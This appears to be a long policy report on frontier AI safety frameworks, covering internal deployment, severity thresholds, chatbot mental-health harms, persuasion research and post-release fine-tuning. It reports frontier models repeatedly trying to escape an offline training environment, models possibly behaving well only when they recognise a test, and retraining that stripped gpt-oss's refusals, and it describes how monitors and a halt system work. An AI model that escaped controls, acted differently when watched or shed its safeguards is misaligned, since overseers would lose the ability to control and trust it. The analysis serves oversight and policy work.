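At the research stage, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection. Its strongest models repeatedly try to break through the barriers, and a monitor stops the job automatically if a model reaches the internet. A central system that OpenAI calls the Control Room can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the Control Room fails, output from frontier research models stops.

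The 35 seconds start when staff give the order, so the Control Room does not help while they are still deciding whether to give it. The automatic stop is probably the more important change for a case like September's, because it does not require a decision.

Before a model moves to internal deployment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. A model is easier to monitor, for example, if it writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning. Some tests check for particular failures, such as evading a security restriction. Others replay records of earlier work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model would behave in the same situations. By default, staff who use Codex must also turn on a system that checks risky actions and refers them back to the user.

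This is much more than the 2025 framework required for internal use, and it applies whether or not a model has reached High for cybersecurity. It still depends heavily on tests that may not predict real behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses whether test results carry over to real use and whether models notice they are being tested. A model that recognizes a test could behave well during it but differently when it gets access to the company's code.

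### Misuse by insiders

Most of these measures are designed for a model that does something its users did not want, rather than for an employee who deliberately uses a model to cause harm. At the High level, OpenAI's 2025 framework ties protection against misuse to external deployment, and the company's legal framework does not clearly cover an employee who misuses a model that follows instructions.

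OpenAI's practice is now better than either document requires. According to 日本時事新聞, its internally deployed models have the same classifiers as the public versions, which block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. So an employee who asks how to make a pathogen should be subject to the same filter as a customer.

Researchers are harder to restrict because they sometimes need to run a model with fewer safeguards to find out what it can do, as in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models at the research stage, and its August description of the monitoring system lists unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Such a system might well detect a researcher who ordered an agent to steal data, but it would be less likely to detect one who asked a few technical questions about a weapon, especially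 if the researcher's job included testing the model's knowledge of weapons.

The hardest case is Apollo's second scenario, misuse by the people in charge. An employee who abuses a model has to hide it from the company, but a chief executive could present the same activity as an authorized project, and the staff who receive the alerts ultimately work for the chief executive. Anthropic's recommended safeguards for automated research include protection against insiders at that level. The Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which is at least above the executives, oversees OpenAI's three-stage process. But the vetoes in OpenAI's September guidelines apply to training runs, so they would not stop someone from misusing a model that has already been trained.

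Records that nobody can alter would help in both cases if someone independent reads them. OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 November, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors could find out whether the monitoring works against a misbehaving model, but OpenAI does not list misuse by its own leaders among the subjects they will examine.

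### What stays undisclosed, and the argument for secrecy

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, when it releases a frontier model. A model that is never released does not reach that stage, so the public may learn about it only if something goes wrong. The summaries that California collects about internal use are confidential.

OpenAI investigates safeguard failures even when they cause no harm, and discloses them where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish it. That group may also check the decisions made at each of the three stages. The people who judged a model safe enough to use could therefore also decide whether to disclose an incident that shows they were wrong.

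Disclosure can also be slow. OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, but 凤凰网 reported the announcement on 29 September. A short delay is reasonable while a company finds and repairs a security flaw, and the company can privately warn affected organizations in the meantime.

Developers have a good argument for flexibility before release. OpenAI points out that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that limited use by staff lets the company discover problems before millions of people have access. Staff found failures in its long-running model this way, and the company suspended access and improved the safeguards. If a law required proof of safety before even staff could use a model, the company would have trouble collecting the evidence. Such a law could also delay safety research, which needs access to the same models. In August, OpenAI made safety and alignment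 work the first to move to its more secure systems, and wrote that meeting the new standards had already caused great cost and delay.

This supports increasing access gradually, but not leaving internal use out of a framework. OpenAI's process now has limits, tests and a review before each increase, and a framework could require all three without fixing every detail. The benefit of finding problems early also depends on limiting the damage, but in July the first people to suffer from the problem worked for another company.

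Companies have the strongest case for secrecy about security details. A full description of how a company isolates and monitors its models would help thieves, and perhaps help a model that read it. Disclosure could also show competitors what a company is working on. But without explaining how its controls work, a developer can disclose that it is using a model above a certain capability level, what kinds of systems the model can reach, and how many serious incidents have occurred. OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal of this kind of information in 2026, though mostly after failures.

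Some outsiders want more than voluntary disclosure. In a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) calls for safeguards that cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested a general duty to prevent harm, which could also cover internal use if Parliament did not make it conditional on release. OpenAI itself wants governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can carry out "pre-deployment evaluations". If deployment there means public release, those evaluations could come after months of internal use.

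A legal duty needs a starting point that a regulator can identify. Release is easy to see, but internal deployment can begin with a few researchers and spread gradually through a company. A more useful trigger might depend on both the model's abilities and what it has access to. A weak model in an isolated system would need few safeguards, while one that could hack well-protected systems would need strong safeguards as soon as it could run code, even in a test. The developer would have to estimate the model's abilities before giving it that access, and allow for the estimate being too low.

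## Severity thresholds and the harms that fall below them

Even a developer that tests every model before release has to choose a severity threshold. Companies have set theirs anywhere from about 50 deaths to a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, and several describe it only in words. The deaths and mental health crises that some families blame on chatbots fall below all of these thresholds, because they happen to one person at a time.

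### How far apart the thresholds are

OpenAI's policy sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy has no general figure, but a footnote gives an idea of the scale. It covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19, which has killed more than seven million people by official counts.

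xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, changed its threshold twice in a year. In August 2025, xAI (2025) concentrated on cyberterrorism and weapons of mass destruction that could kill more than 100 people or cost over $1 billion. In December it switched to California's legal definition, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). By June 2026, xAI (2026) had dropped the figures altogether. The company still checks whether new risk areas meet its "significance and severity thresholds", but it doesn't say what those are.

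The other large developers define severity qualitatively. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "severe" risks, and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers severe risks to public safety. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers threats to national security and "at-scale" risks to the public. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines a catastrophic outcome slightly more fully, as one with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.

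| Developer | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, own policy | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
| xAI, December 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | Over $1 billion in one incident |
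| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure |
| Anthropic | Existential threats | Destabilized global systems |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm | "Severe" harm |
| Meta | Large-scale, devastating harm | Large-scale, devastating harm |
| Microsoft | At-scale harm to public safety | Threats to national security |
| Amazon | Severe harm to public safety | Not stated separately |

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard severity threshold. For comparison, it cites Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. A chemical attack that killed 80 people would pass the threshold xAI used in December 2025, but not xAI's August threshold, the British one or the one in OpenAI's policy.

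OpenAI's own threshold is 40 times its legal one for deaths and 200 times for financial damage, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. Yet the tests in its two documents are nearly identical. For biological weapons, the middle tier in OpenAI's legal document and the High level in its own policy both use the same wording, which describes meaningful help for a novice in making a known threat. The legal document's top tier for cyberattacks also repeats most of the policy's definition of Critical.

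The severity threshold has little effect on how a developer tests for a danger already on its list. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon might contribute to an attack that kills 60 people or 6,000, and no test of the model could show which. The threshold matters much more when the developer decides which dangers to put on the list.

### Small events, repeated events and slow damage

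Some harms are single events too small to meet a severity threshold, such as a man's death after he follows a chatbot's bad medical advice. Others consist of many such events, which would amount to a large harm if added together. Harm can also build up slowly, without a distinct event. For example, a teenager who gradually stops seeing her friends because she prefers talking to a chatbot may be much worse off after two years.

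An invented example shows how much the adding up can matter. OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose a chatbot with that many users contributes to one death a year for every ten million of them:

1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 120 deaths a year

Each death is a separate incident, so the chatbot would not pass a threshold of 50 deaths in one incident even after 1,200 people had died over ten years. A cyberattack that killed 60 people in one night would pass it.

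OpenAI's policy does not require the deaths to occur in a single incident, but reaching 2,000 deaths a year would take one death for every 600,000 users. Even at that rate, the harm would probably not meet the company's requirement that it be instantaneous or irremediable.

The total also depends on how many people use the chatbot. With 12 million users, the same model would contribute to about one death a year. A laboratory test can't measure this difference, but the developer can easily calculate it from its user numbers.

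Finding the 120 deaths would be difficult. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 108,000 suicides in a population of 1.2 billion. If all 120 deaths were suicides, they would increase that total by about 0.1%, far too little to notice in national statistics. Investigators would have to look at individual conversations instead.

The chatbot may also save lives. If it persuaded one in five million users to seek help in time each year, it would prevent 240 deaths a year, twice as many as it contributed to. That would be a good reason to keep it available, but the developer still shouldn't ignore the 120 deaths if a better-designed chatbot could prevent them.

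Developers could reply that rare disasters are still worse on average, but this is true only of the largest disasters, not those closer to the threshold. A pandemic that killed ten million people, with a 1% chance of happening each year, would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year. An attack that killed 10,000 people would easily count as severe under OpenAI's policy, but with the same 1% chance it would cause an average of 100 deaths a year, fewer than the chatbot in the example.

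A developer can write a framework that counts many small losses together. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" from scams that AI has greatly scaled up, including long frauds in which the criminal first befriends the victim. If 200,000 people each lost $5,000, the total would be $1 billion, although no single loss would be remarkable.

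Meta does not say how large the total must be. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that Meta also withholds details of how its threat scenarios would unfold because of security concerns. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much fraud would count. Scams are easier to group than suicides because criminals run them deliberately and often use the same methods on every victim. Still, the example undermines any claim that a framework can only deal with one large event.

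### Mental health and child safety

The best public figures on users in crisis come from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

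| Sign in a given week | Share of users | With 800 million users (2025) | With 1.2 billion users (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have stayed the same, which may be wrong. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in method could change the estimates significantly. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people would have been suicidal anyway and turned to a chatbot because it was free or available at night. Even so, how the model responds to a person in crisis matters to a very large number of people every week.

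Several families say ChatGPT responded badly to messages about self-harm. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing interrupted the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around its safety measures, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

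Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and still continue a conversation it should have stopped. In that case, the lack of a rule requiring anyone to act on the danger would be a bigger problem than any failure by OpenAI to detect it.

More than a dozen private suits have followed. Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general did so on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.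 On 30 October, it announced a community safety report and new protections for teenagers.

Lawsuits have no severity threshold, because a family can sue over a single death. This makes them a better remedy than a safety framework for small-scale harms. But they come after the harm, and the family usually has to prove that a chatbot contributed to it. That is already hard for one death and would be much harder for harm that builds up slowly.

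The evidence on slow damage is weaker. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may be more likely to seek an AI friend, the AI friend may take up time they would have spent with people, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who used AI companions had one too. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time or run an experiment to find out whether companions make people lonelier.

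### The case against lower thresholds

Lowering the severity threshold to one death would be useless, even though a lower threshold is the simplest way to bring these harms into a framework. Every popular chatbot would cross a one-death threshold at every release, as would a search engine or a car. Staff would have to write much the same report each time and would soon stop treating it as a warning. OpenAI published a launch or safety document for a new or updated model on 7 October, 26 October and 5 November 2026, so staff could have to write the report several times in a month.

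A lower threshold would also take attention away from the worst dangers. At OpenAI, the same leaders would have to review reports on both self-harm and biological weapons, and the self-harm report would probably take longer because it would contain real cases. A developer also gets more warning of mental health harms than it would of a pandemic, since OpenAI can count worrying conversations each week and change the model if the number rises.

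Some developers also say they leave out smaller harms because countries disagree about them. Microsoft's broader AI governance programme handles risks that depend heavily on culture, local law and how people use a model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that governments everywhere recognize the dangers that frameworks cover, whereas culture may affect how people see other risks. This argument is reasonable for offensive speech and, to some extent, discrimination, but it hardly applies to the suicide of a child, which people in every country regard as a terrible harm.

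Developers can also add a lower tier without putting every harm through the full process. In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels for "significant but not severe" harm. A model that reaches one needs safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and approval from the company's governance body before public release. It does not need the safety case that Google DeepMind requires at its higher levels.

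So far the lower tier covers only weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind may add other risks as its understanding of the threats develops. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new tier an improvement. The tier's design would allow a similar one for self-harm, but the company would have to define it by how a model behaves rather than by what it can do, since almost any chatbot can say something harmful to a person in distress.

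### Whether product policies do the same job

Developers reply that they already handle these harms elsewhere. Meta describes gradual and partly reversible harms as serious but leaves them to other "safety and integrity processes". Amazon has a responsible AI programme with eight dimensions. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards as a standard part of development, even to models below its thresholds.

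OpenAI's approach is the most relevant to mental health. The company had long tested how its models respond to suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the baseline safety tests it runs on new models before release. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. According to OpenAI's automated grader, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time on over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

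This large improvement came from product work rather than from the Preparedness Framework. But METR lists thresholds, conditions for halting a release and some form of accountability among the elements that frameworks have in common, and product policies are much weaker on these.

#### Thresholds

OpenAI published the scores of 77% and 91% but not the score a model must reach, so readers can't tell whether it would have released the model at 85%. A score of 91% still means 90 bad responses in 1,000 of these conversations. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

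Developers have set numerical limits for ordinary behaviour before. In 2025, xAI said it would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test that puts models under pressure to lie. A model could fail this published condition without causing any deaths, but the standard was very low, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The June 2026 edition of xAI's framework no longer includes it.

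#### Release conditions

Meta has the clearest rule. Every new launch must go through a risk review, which has to show that the risks are "sufficiently mitigated" and that the safeguards are in place. In principle, a reviewer could use this rule to hold back a chatbot that was bad for teenagers. However, Meta's framework does not explain what would count as sufficient for that kind of harm. For catastrophic risks, it requires safeguards that reduce the model's risk to a stated level.

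Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model it released in April, shows the difference. Meta mentions "broader safety testing", but when it sums up why the model was fit for release, it says that catastrophic risks had fallen to an acceptable level.

Microsoft promises to bring the overall risk of all its models to "an appropriate level". It also expects that companies building products on its models will need to do further work on some of the remaining problems, such as bias. Google DeepMind notes that other concerns may lead it to apply stricter safeguards than its framework requires. These practices are sensible, but an outsider could not use any of them to show that a company had broken a commitment.

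#### Outside review

OpenAI consults clinicians and in October 2025 set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose members advise the company but do not decide what it releases. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses companies from the outside and can consider harms their frameworks leave out, such as the industry's move into military work, which its panel raised as an emerging harm. The panel also gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades, which may embarrass a company but cannot delay a release.

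Frameworks are only somewhat better than product policies on outside review, and are still fairly weak. The review of Google DeepMind's framework found that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic aims to have independent experts review its Risk Reports, but those reports are about catastrophic risks.

OpenAI's incident response plan is broader and covers many types of safety incident. Staff can learn of an incident from users, employees, regulators or the press. They investigate the cause and may fix it, but whether OpenAI must report the incident to anyone outside the company depends mainly on the law.

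### A threshold based on rates

A developer could give its product policies more force without lowering the severity threshold in its framework. It could release a model only if the model responds badly less often than a set limit. This limit would not be triggered routinely, because a good model would stay within it.

A fixed minimum score could keep a less safe model in use. Suppose OpenAI had required a score of 95% on its test of difficult conversations about self-harm. The updated GPT-5, at 91%, would have failed, and the older version, at 77%, would have stayed in use. A better rule would let a company replace a model with one that scores higher, but require a fixed minimum for any new product, such as a companion app for teenagers.

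As well as test scores, the company would need to track the weekly share of users in crisis and sample the model's responses to them, because people talk to chatbots for months and test conversations are usually short. If the share of bad responses rose above a set level, someone outside the product team should have the power to restrict the model, for example by ending certain conversations with minors or returning to the previous version. OpenAI evidently had much of this information by 2025, since it could estimate the share of users in crisis.

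A rate of harmful responses is less useful for measuring slow damage, because each response may be harmless on its own. A chatbot that was kind and sensible in every conversation could still leave a lonely teenager lonelier after a year. Only studies that follow the same users for a long time could detect this, and if a company waited for the results before releasing a model, the model would be out of date by then. It is more practical to run the studies while people use the chatbot and agree in advance what the company will change if the results are bad.

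## Persuasion and manipulation, a category moved in and out of scope

Developers defend limiting their safety frameworks to a few harms partly by saying that other policies cover the rest. Persuasion is a good test of this claim because OpenAI once tracked it in its framework, then removed it and named the measures that would replace that tracking. Since then, researchers have measured how well AI models persuade people, and OpenAI has reported on the influence campaigns it caught.

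### How the category came and went

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks and set four levels for it. According to AGORA's copy, OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, while a model could produce it at almost no cost.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | Consequence if safeguards do not lower the risk |
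| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Like a poor-quality article | None |
| Medium | Like a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person | None |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | No release |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | No further development |

OpenAI thought a model at the Critical level could be a weapon for controlling nations, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy.

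In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, without even making it a Research Category. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review, quotes the company's reasons. OpenAI already prohibited the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated misuse. It believed many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as ways to trace where a picture or video came from. It also said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI promised to keep studying how persuasive its models were, but the results could no longer hold up a release under the framework.

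Mowshowitz agrees that society should deal with everyday persuasion, but he doesn't think it could cope with a model at the Critical level. He also argues that persuasion could be irreversible in a way OpenAI's criteria don't cover. People a model has persuaded may not want to undo the harm, and the model could convince them that it isn't dangerous.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory, but a model that reaches it still needs a safety case before public release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 edition, still lists harmful manipulation as a risk.

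Google DeepMind agrees with OpenAI that society can provide much of the defense against this kind of harm, and adds that the harm develops fairly slowly. It concludes only that expensive security for the model's weights isn't justified. These points may justify lighter safeguards, but they don't explain why a developer should stop testing for the harm.

OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back into its documents in its May 2026 framework for regulators, because the EU Code lists it. In that framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

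### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how persuasive models are in conversation comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers are from the UK AI Security Institute.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

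| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

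Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

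False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. These findings complicate that distinction, because a model that produces 37 claims in 14 minutes gives people reasons, but few people could check them all.

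The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects faded. At a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

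Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, these models are clearly beyond the Medium level, since they persuade much better than an ordinary person. It is hard to say whether they reach High, because the standard for that level, "country-wide change agent", is so vague. But the study included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and under the old framework OpenAI would have had to settle the question before releasing it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

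The participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change the political views of people who were using it for their own purposes.

The researchers built a chatbot service and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

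| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Margin of error for that change | -1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The one-point change could therefore be zero, although a more sensitive measure that combined three questions did find a small effect.

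Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the service, but by the end 40% of the group still hadn't seen the subject mentioned. Passing remarks in chats about other things, such as household bills, were evidently also much less persuasive than a proper debate. Even among people who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more arguments but did not change their minds more.

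People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers.

Other features of the experiment make it an uncertain guide to what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a developer could train a model to be more persuasive. They also told the chatbot to be restrained. On the other hand, they chose basic income as the topic because few people have firm views on it. Opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate would probably have been harder to change.

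Political campaigns also struggle to get people to listen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections whose chatbots texted voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them, or 17 in every 1,000. Even if all 17 had a full conversation and moved as far as the volunteers in the open conversation did, the campaign would gain about four votes for every 1,000 voters texted. That could decide a very close race, but it is far from control over an electorate.

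Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This counts against a large effect from AI, but it is only weak evidence that AI had no effect, because many other things can make polls wrong.

### Which of OpenAI's criteria the evidence meets

Of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk, the experiments mainly bear on whether persuasion is measurable and net new.

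Researchers can measure how persuasive models are and detect differences between them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which appeared three months after OpenAI dropped the category, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

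OpenAI's criterion is stricter, since a test must closely track the potential for severe harm. The tenfold gap between open and covert persuasion suggests that a model's score in a debate is a poor guide to its influence in daily life. But tests for biological weapons have a similar gap, since they measure whether a model can help a novice, not whether anyone will carry out an attack. If OpenAI accepts such tests for biology, it can hardly reject persuasion as unmeasurable.

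The results also suggest that AI persuasion is net new, at least in text conversations. In 2021, a campaign could hire skilled canvassers, but the AI was more persuasive than the ones Hackenburg and colleagues paid £140 an hour. A model can also hold thousands of conversations at once.

None of this evidence shows severe harm as OpenAI defines it. The experiments measured opinions about public policy and gifts of less than £1. No one has shown that a model can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. A definition based on deaths and money also fits this hazard poorly, because a manipulated election could badly damage a country without causing deaths or a calculable financial loss.

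Whether the harm is irremediable depends on what people do while they are persuaded. Opinions mostly drifted back within months, which is reassuring about slow changes in public attitudes. But a changed opinion can affect an election if it lasts until polling day, and voters can't take back their votes later. Mowshowitz's scenario, in which people no longer want to reverse the change, would need much stronger and longer-lasting effects than these experiments found.

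OpenAI could therefore reasonably conclude that persuasion should not be a Tracked Category. It has a weaker case for leaving persuasion out of its Research Categories, which are meant for risks that do not yet meet all the criteria.

### What OpenAI's investigations found

Misuse investigations are the part of OpenAI's alternative approach that outsiders can judge best. On 8 October 2026, the company published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two influence campaigns whose accounts it had banned.

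The first was Russian and targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators ran a fake research organization and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the organization published seems to have been original research by these employees. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but mostly to write reports for their superiors.

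The second campaign, which was Iranian, used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far a campaign spreads to real audiences. Tadepalli notes that none of the five campaigns in the company's first report scored above Category 2. The Russian campaign was the first Category 5 campaign that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

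The Russian campaign is a serious exception to the view that influence campaigns using AI achieve nothing, but it is not evidence of highly persuasive AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found false stories in established news outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did. The campaign depended on a believable front organization, human staff and editors who did not check their sources. Testing ChatGPT's persuasiveness before release would not have predicted any of this.

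The case therefore supports OpenAI's use of investigations to counter influence campaigns. The operators' reports to their superiors gave OpenAI a record of what they were doing. But the company announced the bans only after the campaign had reached a large audience, and it can investigate only what people do on its own service.

### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Google DeepMind's work shows that developers can test models for manipulation as well as monitor for it. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate participants, for example in simulated investment decisions or choices between dietary supplements. They measured whether the models succeeded and how often the models used manipulative tactics, with and without instructions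 to do so. The company now bases its manipulation tests, including those for Gemini 3 Pro, on this work.

The models were least successful on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. A developer would therefore need several tests, and King warns that laboratory results may not predict behaviour in the real world. OpenAI is right that a developer would learn little about the overall risk from a single score before release.

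Such tests need not be expensive, however. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of an open conversation reasonably well with about 1,400 people. Paying that many people £12 an hour for a 14-minute task would cost about £4,000, a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models. The company would also have to pay staff to design the study, but could reuse the design for each new model.

Monitoring shows how often people have the kind of conversation in which persuasion works, which these tests don't measure. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and that about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. A developer that knew both these shares and how persuasive a model is could estimate the model's likely influence much better than from either alone.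 It could also agree in advance to add safeguards if either rose sharply.

Misuse investigations and limits on political campaigning are not designed to catch a company that steers its own chatbot. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. That was easy to spot, but a subtler change might not be. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions at different times and look for a political shift in its answers. Auditors could check answers from OpenAI's models against the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and would not need access to private conversations.

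## Changes others make to a model after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the altered copy may do things that the original would not or could not do. OpenAI could ban the accounts behind the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns because the operators used its own service, but it could not have stopped them from running a downloaded model on their own computers.

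### How people change a model

The most direct way to change a released model is to train it further, which is usually called fine-tuning. A hospital might train a model on its own medical notes, and a criminal might train one on examples of successful hacks. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them often remains in the weights, and brief training that rewards compliance can bring it out. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers retrained it, it scored higher than human experts, so the first score was a very poor guide to what people could do with the weights.

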